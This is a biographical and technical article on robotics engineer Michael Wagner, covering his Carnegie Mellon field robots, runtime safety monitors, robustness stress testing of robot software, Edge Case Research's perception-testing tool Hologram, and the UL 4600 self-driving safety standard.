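# Michael Wagner: from Carnegie Mellon robotics to Edge Case Research

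## Building robots at Carnegie Mellon, and the move into safety

Michael Wagner is a robotics engineer in Pittsburgh and a co-founder of Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines. From 1999 he wrote software at Carnegie Mellon University for robots that worked in Antarctica, the Canadian Arctic and Chile's Atacama Desert. Around 2006 he turned to robot safety. He started the company around 2014 with Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of software inside machines. Wagner was chief executive until October 2024, when he became chief product officer.

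Wagner worked in two units of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. The Field Robotics Center builds robots for deserts, ice sheets and, eventually, other planets. The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), which is away from the main campus, develops robots for industrial and government sponsors. In a biography for a February 2015 seminar at the institute, Wagner says he was software lead on five Field Robotics Center expeditions between 1999 and 2006 and worked on safety from 2006 on. The biography lists him as Senior Commercialization Specialist at NREC, a post he held while running Edge Case Research, then a young company.

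A few terms recur throughout his career. Autonomy software lets a machine sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act without a human operator. Perception is the part of that software that turns raw camera or laser data into information such as "there is a person on the left." Level 4 is the industry's grade for automation that drives without human supervision, but only within stated conditions. A taxi with nobody at the wheel would qualify if it kept to one city and parked itself in heavy snow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, someone might claim that a truck will always stop when told to, break that claim into smaller ones about brakes, radios and code, and attach test results to each.

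None of this vocabulary mattered much to the first robots Wagner worked on, which had almost nobody near them to hurt.

### Nomad and the meteorites

Antarctica is the best place on Earth to collect meteorites because the cold, dry ice preserves them and the flow of the glaciers gathers them into particular areas. On some blue ice fields every visible rock is a meteorite, but in a moraine the ice also carries ordinary rocks to the surface, so a searcher has to tell the two apart. In January 2000 a Carnegie Mellon team took a four-wheeled robot called Nomad to Elephant Moraine to try to do this. NASA paid for the robot's development and the National Science Foundation supported the expedition.

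Nomad drove back and forth in strips and photographed the rocks it passed. When one looked promising, the robot manoeuvred until its arm could hold a spectrometer probe over it. The probe shone white light on the rock and measured how much the rock reflected at each wavelength. *Bayes Networks on Ice*, by Pedersen, Apostolopoulos and Whittaker, describes how Nomad analysed these measurements. The software reduced each spectrum from more than 1,000 numbers to 13 features, mostly the positions and sizes of peaks and troughs, and passed them to a Bayes network, a probability model that combines uncertain clues. For each type of rock, the network held a table of how probable each reading was. Each labelled sample added to a running tally for its rock type, and a reading's probability was its share of that tally. The network used these tables to calculate the probability that the rock was a meteorite.

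The classifier's tallies were easy to update, which helped when it performed worse on the moraine than it had on laboratory samples. It improved noticeably once the team added ten local specimens to its training. It continued to fail on rust-coated dolerites and basalts, which nobody had expected to find there and which reflect strongly at 900 nanometres, as many meteorites do. The field test set held 40 rocks and only four meteorites, so the accuracy curves are based on very little data.

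Wagner, then a research programmer, spent six weeks in the field and received an Antarctic Service Medal. His technical contribution is clearest in *The Science Autonomy System of the Nomad Robot* (Wagner, Apostolopoulos and colleagues, 2001), which describes the three-tiered control software that tied together sensing, driving, classification and mission planning.

Nomad was the first robot to find a meteorite on the ice and distinguish it from the rocks around it. The usual count of its finds is five, as given in *Technology and Field Demonstration of Robotic Search for Antarctic Meteorites* (Apostolopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2000). In *Experimenter's Notebook*, his archive of notes from the expedition, Wagner (2000) counts three meteorites that the robot found and classified autonomously, and five that it classified correctly in total, among 42 samples. SpaceNews carried the announcement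 that Nomad had labelled seven specimens as meteorites, of which an expert confirmed five and set two aside for more study. Three is probably the right number for meteorites that Nomad both found and classified without help. The search was slow and covered little ground, and Apostolopoulos, Pedersen and colleagues (2001) acknowledge in *Robotic Antarctic Meteorite Search* that the robot had trouble placing its sensors reliably.

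### Hyperion follows the sun

The next robot, Hyperion, was a prototype for a planetary rover that would stay in sunlight by travelling against the planet's rotation, and so never run out of power. It carried no scientific instruments. NASA funded this robot too. Wagner designed the control, localization (working out where the robot is) and perception systems for Hyperion and later for Zoë, another NASA rover.

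The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute published a description of Hyperion in 2001. The robot weighed 156 kilograms and carried 3.5 square metres of solar panel, mounted upright to catch the low polar sun. In typical light the panel supplied about 200 watts to run the whole robot. The software used a terrain map, the robot's position and a clock to compute where and when shadows would fall, then planned a route that kept the solar panel generating power. A pair of cameras modelled the ground ahead so that the robot could steer round rocks. Because the cameras could miss things, a laser scanner swept a line just in front of the robot as a "virtual bumper", and the robot stopped at once if anything appeared there. A health monitor called for human help when the robot could not find a path or its sensors behaved oddly.

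The test took place in July 2001 on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the summer sun never sets. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Summary Report* (2001), dated 19 July, recorded a 6.1-kilometre circuit in 24 hours, with more than 95% of the mission autonomous and the batteries full at the start and end. *Stereo Vision Based Navigation for Sun-Synchronous Exploration* (Urmson, Dias and Simmons, 2002) put the autonomous share of a 6.1-kilometre traverse at 90%. The lower figure is probably safer, because the field report went out before anyone had analysed the logs. *Sun-Synchronous Robotic Exploration* (Wettergreen, Tompkins and colleagues, 2005), which Wagner co-authored, reports two such circuits in all.

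### Zoë and life in the desert

In 2003 the team laid Hyperion's solar panel flat to suit the higher sun of northern Chile and drove it into the Atacama, parts of which had gone decades without measurable rain. They wanted to learn where microbes live there, which meant visiting many spots because the habitats are small and far apart. So the team built a faster and stronger rover, Zoë, for two more seasons in 2004 and 2005. It was meant to drive at least one kilometre per command.

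Zoë had no steering motor. Both axles pivoted freely, and software turned them by running the wheels at different speeds. Wagner was first author of a 2005 paper on this scheme. Wettergreen, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Long-Distance Autonomous Survey and Mapping in the Robotic Investigation of Life* (2008) that the rover could not use satellite positioning, since Mars has none. It combined wheel rotations, tilt sensors and a gyroscope, and took its absolute heading from a camera that tracked the sun. The team wanted position errors below 5% of the distance travelled. That required a heading accurate to three degrees, because a rover three degrees off course ends up about five metres to one side for every hundred it drives.

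Zoë detected obstacles with a pair of cameras that covered the ground from one to seven metres ahead. About four times a second, the software rebuilt its map and scored a set of possible arcs. Each score was the penalty for driving the arc plus the estimated penalty for getting from its end to the goal. The rover drove a fraction of the arc with the lowest total, then scored the options again. It treated ground it couldn't see as passable, but the cameras viewed each patch roughly a dozen times before the wheels reached it.

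Wagner also integrated the fluorescence imager, the instrument used to look for life. It sat in the rover's shadow and fired a very short flash of blue light at the soil. Chlorophyll absorbs blue light and gives off a faint infrared glow, and the flash was bright enough for that glow to outshine the sunlight at the same wavelength. With dyes, the imager could also detect proteins and carbohydrates. *Second Experiments in the Robotic Investigation of Life in the Atacama Desert* (Wettergreen, Cabrol and colleagues, 2005) reports that in 2004 the imager revealed lichens and other organisms with chlorophyll near the coast. In the dry core of the desert, it detected almost no chlorophyll but more protein and carbohydrate than the scientists had expected.

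Wagner's 2015 biography slightly overstates Zoë's autonomy when it credits the imager with letting the rover "autonomously detect life". Zoë ran its instruments by itself in 2005, but scientists in Pittsburgh made the 2004 identifications by studying the images, and software to make those judgments on board was still in development in 2008.

The driving record is easier to assess, because the team logged the cause every time a run ended.

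| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous runs | 272 | 301 |
| Total distance | 55 km | 202 km |
| Average run | 208 m | 672 m |
| Longest run | 3.3 km | 6.3 km |
| Runs over 1 km | 10 | 64 |
| Runs that ended in success | 45% | 47% |
| Faults that could have ended a real mission | 14 | 0 |

The success rate hardly changed (and the 2004 figure includes runs that stopped only because somebody changed the goal), but the failures became less serious. In 2004, one run in twenty ended with something like a collision or a slide down an embankment. A year later none did, though the runs were three times as long and often in harder terrain. Wettergreen and colleagues partly credit the fault log, which they used to find what to fix.

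For safety, a person stood nearby during the experiments, usually 100 to 1,000 metres from the rover, but within ten metres of it near cliffs.

### A checker for an 8.5-tonne robot

Wagner was the system-safety lead for the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an unmanned military vehicle with a target weight of 8,500 kilograms and a target speed of 80 kilometres per hour. Soldiers were supposed to work next to vehicles like it. A person standing nearby can serve as the safety system for a 198-kilogram rover moving at walking pace, but not for a vehicle this heavy and fast.

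In a 2009 talk to a defence-industry conference, *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, Wagner, Koopman and colleagues started from the usual precautions for unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs): barriers and a long distance between the machine and people. These precautions work on a test range but are useless in the field. The team instead proposed leaving the complicated driving software alone, assuming it would sometimes fail, and adding a second, much smaller computer called the Safety Monitor. The monitor had a short list of rules and could only stop the vehicle.

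Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), call this arrangement a doer/checker pair. The doer does the normal work, and nobody has to trust it. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so engineers must develop it to a much higher standard, which is practical because it is simple.

An operator might set a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour when soldiers are walking beside the vehicle. The driving software could break that limit by misreading the message, failing to store the new limit, failing to apply it to its commands, or sending a correct command to a faulty wheel controller. Wagner's team wrote a single rule to stop the vehicle if its measured speed exceeded the operator's limit, rather than trying to catch each fault. The monitor read the limit from the operator's data packets and the speed from the wheels. If the vehicle was travelling at 30 kilometres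 per hour, the monitor cut a signal to the emergency-stop controller, and mechanical brakes came on. The fail-safe brakes engaged when a signal disappeared, so a broken wire would also stop the vehicle.

That leaves an obvious hole. If the monitor's speed reading is wrong, the rule is worthless, and the reading came from a supplier's motor controllers whose inner workings the team could not inspect. So they added magnetic sensors in the wheel hubs, wired straight to the monitor. The finished list told the monitor to stop the vehicle if any one of five things happened:

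1. the operator commanded an emergency stop;
2. the operator's control unit went silent;
3. the driving software went silent;
4. the speed exceeded the operator's limit;
5. the two speed measurements disagreed.

After a stop, the vehicle remained stopped until every rule was satisfied again and the operator pressed reset. If the monitor failed a self-check, it halted and a separate hardware timer triggered the brakes.

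The 2009 slides describe the same design without using the words "doer" and "checker", and the Demonstrator did use it. Wagner's team describe building the monitor into the vehicle, and according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs*, the Demonstrator was the first unmanned ground vehicle to have one. It is less clear how well the monitor worked. The 2009 talk includes a plan to check every rule with a full-system test, a bench test, a unit test and a code review, but no results. Koopman's slide on the vehicle, from nine years later, has only the caption "Safety critical speed limit enforcement".

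The approach has limits that better testing would not remove. It requires that stopping be safe, which is usually true for a slow vehicle in a field but often false on a motorway. The rules also cover only what a simple device can measure, such as speed. To tell reliably whether the shape ahead is a person or a bush, a checker would need perception as complicated as the doer's. Koopman makes the same division in 2018, giving doer/checker designs for control and planning but putting three question marks for perception that relies on machine learning.

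Wagner's 2015 biography also lists him as system-safety lead for the Hybrid Safety System, which he doesn't describe, and for Tartan Rescue, Carnegie Mellon's team in a disaster-response robot contest run by the Pentagon's research agency.

### Why he moved

Wagner's usual explanation for the change of direction comes from biographies from his company years. According to one, for a Transportation Research Board (TRB) conference session, he watched autonomy become commercial while safety engineering techniques "weren't keeping up", and fixing this had been the focus of his career since 2006. The date matches his 2015 account, but the motive fits the later years better than 2006, when there was little commercial autonomy. The explanation is also convenient for a company that sells safety engineering. The problem in the 2009 talk is narrower and more practical: soldiers could not yet work safely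 beside these machines.

By 2015 he had a more philosophical version. In the abstract of his seminar that February, he argued that traditional software safety, which gathers evidence in favour of a system, suits self-driving cars badly because they depend on complex software and on generalising from examples. He proposed borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns trust by surviving serious attempts to refute it. For an engineer, that means trying to break the robot, as the NREC project he was managing at the time, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures, was set up to do.

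## Stress testing robot software and founding Edge Case Research

Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) began with an idea that Koopman had already tried on desktop computers. In the late 1990s he led Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon project that tested operating-system functions by calling them with bad values from a short list. The list included a pointer to nothing, the largest whole number the machine could store, and NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation that has no answer, such as zero divided by zero. The Ballista team tested 30 systems, including Windows 95 to XP, and found 57 functions that would crash the whole operating system after one bad call. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, a 2018 paper on ASTAA by Hutchison, Zizyte, Wagner, Koopman and colleagues, reports that the same list kept finding faults in new systems.

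The US Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center paid to extend the method to robots, with Koopman as principal investigator and Wagner as project manager. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* explains that military testers already put unmanned vehicles through standard trials of mobility, endurance and operating temperature, but had nothing as rigorous for the software.

### Tampering with a robot's messages

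Robot software is usually a set of separate programs that send one another messages. One program reports the wheel speed, another lists obstacles, and another decides where to go next. Testers normally can't find interesting failures until the robot has started up and entered the right mode, and after that the robot needs a steady supply of sensible feedback. If a tester sends it messages invented from scratch, the robot will mostly reject them.

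The ASTAA team therefore altered real messages on a running robot or simulation, a method they called interception testing. First, an engineer used the robot's documentation to list its messages, the fields in each one, its startup and shutdown steps, and its safety rules. Each rule had to be checkable by a computer, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is on". Software then generated the test cases. Each test case overwrote one field in every message of a certain type on a certain channel between two randomly chosen times. The new value came from a dictionary organised by data type, so a decimal number might become infinity or NaN. Everything else passed through unchanged, while a monitor checked for crashes, hangs and broken rules.

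When the robot failed, the software replayed the log with fewer and fewer messages until it had the smallest set that still caused the failure. Then it identified which fields in those messages mattered. This didn't work on systems that couldn't replay a log.

Suppose a vehicle has a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour, and its controller checks whether each speed reading is greater than the limit. The measured wheel speed is 8, but for two seconds ASTAA changes that number to negative infinity on its way to the controller. Negative infinity is not greater than 10, so the reading passes the check. The controller also calculates that the vehicle is going far too slowly, and opens the throttle. The monitor still receives the true wheel speed, and records a violation as soon as that speed exceeds 10. No program has crashed, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed the problem.

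The team found real bugs very like this one. One robotic vehicle obeyed its speed limit going forwards but not in reverse, because its speed was then negative and the software compared it with the limit without removing the minus sign. Removing the sign would also deal with negative infinity, which becomes plus infinity and exceeds any limit, but it would not deal with NaN. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a check for whether the speed is greater than the limit never detects it, and one robot that received a NaN speed accelerated indefinitely. The safe check lets the vehicle continue only if "the speed is at or below the limit" is true.

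### What the tests found

Over five years the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, the motion planner for an autonomous helicopter and the planner for an unmanned naval vessel. Hutchison and colleagues had permission to discuss 11 of these projects, in which the team found more than 150 bugs.

About 69% of the bugs showed up as a crash or a hang. That share was high partly because many of the systems had no written safety rules to violate. In one system with written rules, 64% of the bugs were violations that would not have shown up as a crash or a hang. The robots without written rules probably had dangerous faults that the tests could not detect.

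One bad value in a single field could trigger 42% of the bugs, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. Only 12 bugs needed repeated bad data. But the rest of the message often had to be right too, with as many as 10 to 14 fields meeting particular conditions. Of the 133 bugs the team could classify this way, 74 also needed the robot to have started up properly or to keep running afterwards. A live message already meets most of those conditions, while a tester composing one at random would almost never meet them.

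Most of the bugs would also have been easy to prevent. Simple checks for impossible values would have stopped 58 of them, and checks that related fields agreed with each other (for example, that an array's stated size matches its height times its width) would have stopped another 40. Neither kind of check would have stopped the remaining 14.

The developers sometimes dismissed the team's findings. In one case, the team found that a bad input could send the joint of a robot arm to an unlimited negative angle, so that the arm could hit the robot's own base. The developers called the input implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot and seriously damaged the expensive tool at the end of the arm, and then they fixed it. In a radio interview with Nootbaar, *How To Find A Computer Bug In Self-Driving Car Software*, Wagner said developers often told him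 that a bug would never occur in practice. He said accidents often start after something else has already failed, when the system is no longer behaving as its designers expect.

A later project at NREC addressed that objection. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020) started with a fault in one small unit of code and worked outwards to find an external input that would trigger it. Wagner and Koopman were again co-authors.

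The ASTAA results have some weaknesses. Most of the systems were prototypes, so the bug count is weak evidence about finished products. The team didn't run other testing methods on the same robots, so it is unknown how many of the bugs a cheaper method would have found. More than half of the bugs came from testing components in isolation, often by altering and replaying old logs, which is much simpler than live interception.

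### Trying to prove the car unsafe

Wagner's February 2015 seminar supplied a theory for this kind of work. The supporting evidence that safety engineers usually collect is hard to get for a pedestrian detector that has learned from examples, because nobody has written down what makes something a pedestrian. In *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, Koopman and Wagner identify the weak point as an unstated assumption that the training examples represent everything the machine will meet in the real world. If the test examples come from the same places as the training examples, the tests rely on the same assumption, and thousands of correct answers may prove very little. Wagner turned to Popper because a single wrong answer is still informative.

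David Kohanbash, a robotics engineer who had often worked with Wagner, wrote up the advice from the talk in Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015). The advice was to test in the field until errors become rare, then simulate the next million miles. Developers should worry more about the range of inputs than about how long the software has run, although some faults, such as memory leaks, take time to appear. They should also turn requirements into rules that a computer checks continuously, because a broken rule always means something is wrong. Kohanbash admits to some embellishment, so the wording may not be Wagner's.

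Popper's philosophy fits ASTAA better than it fits the decision to put a car on the road. One counterexample refutes the claim that a vehicle never exceeds its speed limit, but not the claim that it is acceptably safe, which allows for some failures and concerns how often they happen. The approach also has no obvious stopping point. If testers fail to break the car, it may be safe, or they may not have tried the right things. At some stage somebody has to argue that the car is safe, and attempts at refutation are probably most useful as evidence within that argument.

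Showing that a car is safe enough by test driving alone would take an impractical number of miles. Aircraft and rail engineers typically allow about one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours, which Koopman and Wagner translate into one every 114,077 years of continuous running. In his 2018 slides, Koopman did a similar calculation for cars. If a critical mishap may happen only once in 100 million miles, testers need to drive three to ten times that distance to have any confidence in the rate. The upper end of that range, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

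Even that might not help much. Suppose a car meets some unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, engineers will see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck they can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they will see only 1% of them in the same distance. After they fix those, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Koopman suspected that real roads were closer to the second case, but he put a question mark after it on his slide.

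In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed reaching rare cases more efficiently through fault injection, the technique of deliberately introducing errors that ASTAA had used. They also recommended pairing the complicated driving software with a simpler safety monitor, as Wagner had done on the Army's Autonomous Platform Demonstrator. They accepted that certifying the driving algorithms remained very hard. Designing the vehicle so that existing safety methods could cover the most important parts seemed more achievable to them.

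Fault injection like ASTAA's solves only part of the problem. Feeding software bad numbers from a dictionary is a good way to expose code that mishandles broken data, but it doesn't test how the software responds to a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in its training set.

### Koopman and the company

Before working on robots, Koopman was a US Navy submarine officer, then designed processors at Harris Semiconductor and embedded systems at United Technologies Research Center. In 1996 he returned to Carnegie Mellon, where he had earned his doctorate. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that his first work on self-driving safety was for the university's NavLab project. In 1995, the project's car had travelled 2,800 miles to San Diego with hands off the steering wheel for 98% of the way. In his view, the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the remaining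 2%.

Koopman was also an expert witness in the lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, which he blamed on bad software. Toyota disputed that, and its $1.2 billion settlement with the US Justice Department in 2014 concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals.

Edge Case Research's own documents give different years for when Wagner and his co-founder started the company. Its *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), a paper for the City of Pittsburgh, gives 2014 in its description of the firm and 2013 in both founders' career histories. Among outside sources, Built In's *Edge Case Research* gives 2013 and Ansys Advantage (2020) gives 2014. The most likely explanation is that the two men started work in 2013 and formally set up the company the next year.

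Wagner told Ansys Advantage that they had watched autonomy move out of university labs and seen "an amazing opportunity" to make it safer. The same article attributes an almost identical sentence to Koopman, which suggests someone in marketing wrote both.

Wagner stayed at NREC well after the company was founded. His career history in the Pittsburgh paper listed the university post as current in April 2017, and the 2018 paper on ASTAA gives it as his affiliation. His title there, commercialization specialist, helps explain the overlap, but he was managing a publicly funded research project while running the firm that turned it into a product. According to Koopman, the company's first product, Switchboard, was a commercial version of ASTAA. The company also received defense money directly. Inknowvation's *Edge Case Research LLC* lists a 2015 award of $1,149,621 for stress testing in simulation.

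Koopman was chief scientist in 2017 and chief technology officer by 2020. It is unclear when he gave up that role. In February 2020 he was still signing articles on behalf of the company, such as *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020). When he introduced himself to Congress in July 2023, he mentioned his professorship, his books and his part in writing the safety standard UL 4600, but no company post, so he had probably left by then. According to GBH's *Philip Koopman*, he is now an emeritus faculty member at Carnegie Mellon and a consultant on embedded systems and the safety of AI in physical machines.

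### The argument with the carmakers

In January 2017 the company had about ten people in Pittsburgh's Lawrenceville neighbourhood. Aupperlee (2017), in *Pittsburgh tech firm searches for bugs in self-driving software*, reported about 25 clients in defence, cars, finance and internet-connected devices. Nootbaar counted about 20, most of them small local startups. The company was working with the Army on self-driving truck convoys. Its engineers simulated failed sensors and fed software strange data, such as a black pixel in the wrong place or a speed of negative infinity.

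Wagner compared part of the process to the game Battleship. Once the software found a bad input, it tried nearby inputs to measure the extent of the problem. Because the code ran in simulation, the company could run thousands of tests in parallel within minutes without risking hardware. It hoped to release an off-the-shelf version in the first quarter of 2017, and eventually to suggest repairs.

Wagner also complained to Aupperlee that companies developing self-driving cars needed this sort of testing but were "not yet doing this." He blamed a cultural gap between roboticists, who concentrated on finding the right algorithm, "perhaps rightfully so", and safety engineers, who worried about how it would fail. He similarly told Design World that researchers and the people deploying the technology had little contact and had to start talking to each other.

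The carmakers said they were paying attention. General Motors had 40 test vehicles on the road every day and was also testing its software in as many simulated scenarios as it could devise. Ford said it put policies, procedures and safeguards in place before introducing new technology. Uber's software director had said the previous November that the company had hired people with experience of autopilot software and the risks of space travel.

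None of the companies said whether they fed their software invalid data. GM came closest by describing tests across many driving scenarios, but Wagner's point was that such tests would miss the bugs that invalid data can expose. GM also said that its system was learning and so changed from one day to the next, which makes repeated testing more important. But Wagner offered no evidence from inside GM, Ford or Uber, and the ASTAA results came mostly from prototypes. He was right that the public had little information, but it is much harder to say whether the big developers were actually neglecting robustness.

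He and Koopman wanted outsiders to review the software, citing past failures in cars. Their company sold such reviews, which gave them a commercial interest but doesn't make their argument wrong. A company under pressure to launch a product also has an interest in how its own tests turn out.

### A safety case for Pittsburgh

The April 2017 paper to the city replied to a request for information about smart streetlights. Edge Case Research used it to propose a much broader "safety case for Pittsburgh", which would show that self-driving cars could operate in the city without putting pedestrians and other drivers at unacceptable risk.

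Koopman and Wagner had earlier recommended introducing driverless vehicles in stages, starting with a safety operator, detailed maps, closed roads and good weather. The company now suggested changing the streets as well. Police officers directing traffic could carry beacons to signal what was happening to every nearby car. A school bus could transmit a signal when its stop sign swung out, so that a car would stop even if its cameras failed to recognise the bus. The paper reproduces a well-known experiment in which a change too small for a person to notice made a neural network miss a school bus completely. Road signs could contain radio tags with instructions for vehicles, and pedestrians could have devices to signal that they wanted to cross.

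The school-bus transmitter is the most convincing of these, because the city or the bus operator could fit one to every bus. The pedestrian device is the least convincing, because many people would not carry one and a car would still have to stop for them, so the car's developer could not rely on the signal. The company accepted that the equipment itself would need to survive faults and cyberattacks and have its own safety case.

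The plan also raised the question of who should pay, since the city would invest in equipment partly to make up for defects in private companies' cars. Edge Case Research argued that in return Pittsburgh would attract developers and gain some public oversight that federal policy did not provide. US guidelines let manufacturers certify the safety of their own self-driving vehicles, which the company said was not allowed in aerospace, rail, medicine, chemical processing or nuclear power.

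## Hologram, the UL 4600 standard and outside investors

In 2018 Edge Case Research began work on Hologram, a product for testing perception software. Unlike ASTAA, which had found bugs by feeding robots invalid data, Hologram used ordinary video from test drives, where the data is valid but the software may still miss a pedestrian.

Developers normally look for such misses by comparing the software's output with hand-drawn boxes around every object in every frame. Ansys (2020), a simulation-software company that sold Hologram as part of its product SCADE Vision, estimated that drawing these boxes takes about 800 hours of work for each hour of footage. At that rate, labeling ten hours of driving would take four people a year. Test fleets record far more than that, so developers label only a fraction of their video.

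### Comparing a detector with itself

Hologram doesn't need labels. The developer supplies raw video and the detector, the neural network that draws boxes around people, cars and signs. Hologram runs the video through the detector and records the boxes. It then blurs or sharpens the video so slightly that a person would still recognise everything in it, runs it through the detector again, and compares the two sets of boxes frame by frame.

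Small differences are normal. A large one suggests that the detector barely found the object, so Hologram marks it in orange as a weak detection. It marks apparent misses in red. Analysts can also review the frames before a successful detection. If a box flickers orange for a few frames and then stays green, the detector had trouble with the object when it first came into view.

In one example from Ansys, the detector finds a stop sign, then finds it only weakly, loses it and finds it again. It does the same with stop signs in several other scenes. An analyst looks at the flagged frames, suspects that leaves behind the signs are the cause, and tags the frames accordingly. The analyst can then search the unlabelled video for more stop signs in front of leafy trees and check whether the detector finds those consistently. If it doesn't, the developer knows what kind of footage to add before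 retraining it. People still have to examine frames and label the new training examples, but they can skip most of the video.

Ansys claimed that this found problems 30 times faster than manual analysis, but didn't explain how it measured the difference. It had also invested in Edge Case Research, so it had two reasons to praise the product.

In his October 2018 slides, Koopman showed some of Hologram's early findings. One detector mistook a lane marking for an object and missed a real cyclist. Other findings involved a person in front of a dark vehicle and a person next to a light pole. He concluded that perception failures often depend on what surrounds the object, and noted that the technology was still in development.

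The company at first described a much more ambitious tool than one that blurs and sharpens video. According to Fierce Electronics' *Collaborators Hit The Gas On Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, it planned to map Pittsburgh's streets in 3D with another firm, Kaarta, and use the maps to pilot Hologram, which would turn each recorded scenario into a million realistic variations. In the version Ansys sold, customers had to combine Hologram with Ansys's own simulation products to get large numbers of scenario variants.

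### Blur, haze and missing people

Wagner and Koopman also worked on the research behind this method at NREC. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (August 2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested several of the best person detectors of the time on degraded images. They used stereo images, which come from pairs of cameras and so contain information about distance.

Real haze hides far objects more than near ones, and a badly focused lens blurs objects at some distances more than others, so the team used the stereo data to imitate both effects more realistically than a uniform filter could. They also tried simpler changes that ignored distance. In some cases, a detector's results on the simple changes predicted its results on the realistic ones, which helps anyone who has only ordinary video.

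Some detectors failed badly after changes that a person would barely notice. The team measured this using the score from 0 to 1 that a detector gives each possible person. Developers choose a threshold, and the detector ignores anything that scores below it. If blur lowers a real person's score, developers can lower the threshold so that the detector still finds that person, but it will then raise more false alarms.

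The worst examples in *Putting image manipulations in context* come from a neural network called MS-CNN. Under moderate blur or haze, keeping the person detected meant accepting between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. A detector that originally raised one false alarm in 10,000 images would raise one in every ten after a thousandfold increase. After a hundred-thousandfold increase, it would raise ten in every image, more than any car could brake for. But the team picked these images because they showed the largest changes, so they are weak evidence of MS-CNN's average performance.

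The researchers' images had labels showing where the people were. Hologram usually has no such labels. If a slight blur makes a pedestrian disappear from the output, the developer has found a weakness, but if the output stays the same, the detector may be right both times or wrong both times. Ansys described a detector that found pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker because its training data contained no neon yellow vests like his. Hologram compares the detector's output on the original and altered video, so it could flag that worker only if the detector picked him up in at least one frame or version.

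A flagged frame does not show that the car would have done anything dangerous. Losing a pedestrian for two frames at 100 metres may be harmless, while losing one for two seconds at ten metres could be fatal. To tell the difference, a developer has to test the detector together with the software that tracks objects and controls the brakes.

The detectors from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, but the method became common. In 2019, *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* provided standard sets of corrupted images, on which ordinary detectors fell to as little as 30–60% of their original performance. Retraining them on images redrawn in different visual styles helped substantially. Pezzementi's team, which still included Wagner and Koopman, published a longer study in 2021. Developers can now get similar tests free. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of an open-source toolkit,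 adds haze according to distance, much as the NREC team did. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends checking such results against data from real operation before deployment. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compared many ways of altering images in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Researchers also increasingly run the altered images through a complete simulated car, because mistakes on recorded video don't reliably predict how the whole system will drive.

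### A standard for the argument

Even a very good perception test provides only one piece of evidence about a driverless car, and somebody has to decide what else is needed. On 26 April 2018, Wagner gave a guest talk about self-driving development at an event run by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the organisation whose safety labels appear on household appliances. The month before, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL's standards programme manager, Deborah Prince, began discussing the development of a standard with Wagner after the event. UL published the standard, UL 4600, on 1 April 2020.

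UL 4600 sets rules for the safety case instead of listing tests, which people who knew UL's other work might have expected. It leaves the design to the developer and doesn't require lidar (laser sensing), for example. Self-driving companies had not settled on one set of sensors, one kind of software or one way of testing, and UL didn't want to choose for them. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, "We're standardizing the safety case." He pointed to medical devices as a precedent, including a standard for infusion pumps that helps manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards.

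Most of the 281 pages list things a developer might forget, from lightning hitting a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each clause contains a requirement and a set of prompts, graded from mandatory down to recommended. Koopman said developers need to deal only with the items that matter for their vehicle. A company whose cars never leave a warm desert city, for instance, could explain why it had not studied snow ploughs. A company that claimed its cars reliably recognise stop signs would need evidence, which could include results from a test like Hologram's.

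Underwriters Laboratories (2020) states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk, doesn't cover road testing and has no requirements about the ethics of releasing a product. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while accepting different crash rates. Each company must explain why it considers its rate acceptable. That explanation is useful to an assessor, but passengers can't use it to tell which car is safer.

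Edge Case Research worked with UL on the draft of UL 4600 from early on. Koopman was the lead technical contributor and in effect the main author. A panel of 31 experts then proposed changes, considered hundreds of comments and voted to approve the text. Its members came from developers such as Uber, Aurora and Argo AI, as well as Nissan, Intel, the US Department of Transportation, several universities and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. The panel's breadth makes it hard to dismiss UL 4600 as one company's sales document, though Edge Case Research did benefit from it. Wagner later said on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast that after helping to publish the standard, the company built technology to help customers meet it.

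On the same podcast, about two and a half years after publication, Wagner described how he thought a safety case for a self-driving car should differ from older ones. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers typically finish the document when they finish the system. A driverless car will encounter unexpected situations after launch, so its safety case also has to explain how the developer will watch for them. Developers do this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If one claim is that the car rarely loses sight of a pedestrian, for example, the developer could count how often that happens on the road and investigate if the number rises.

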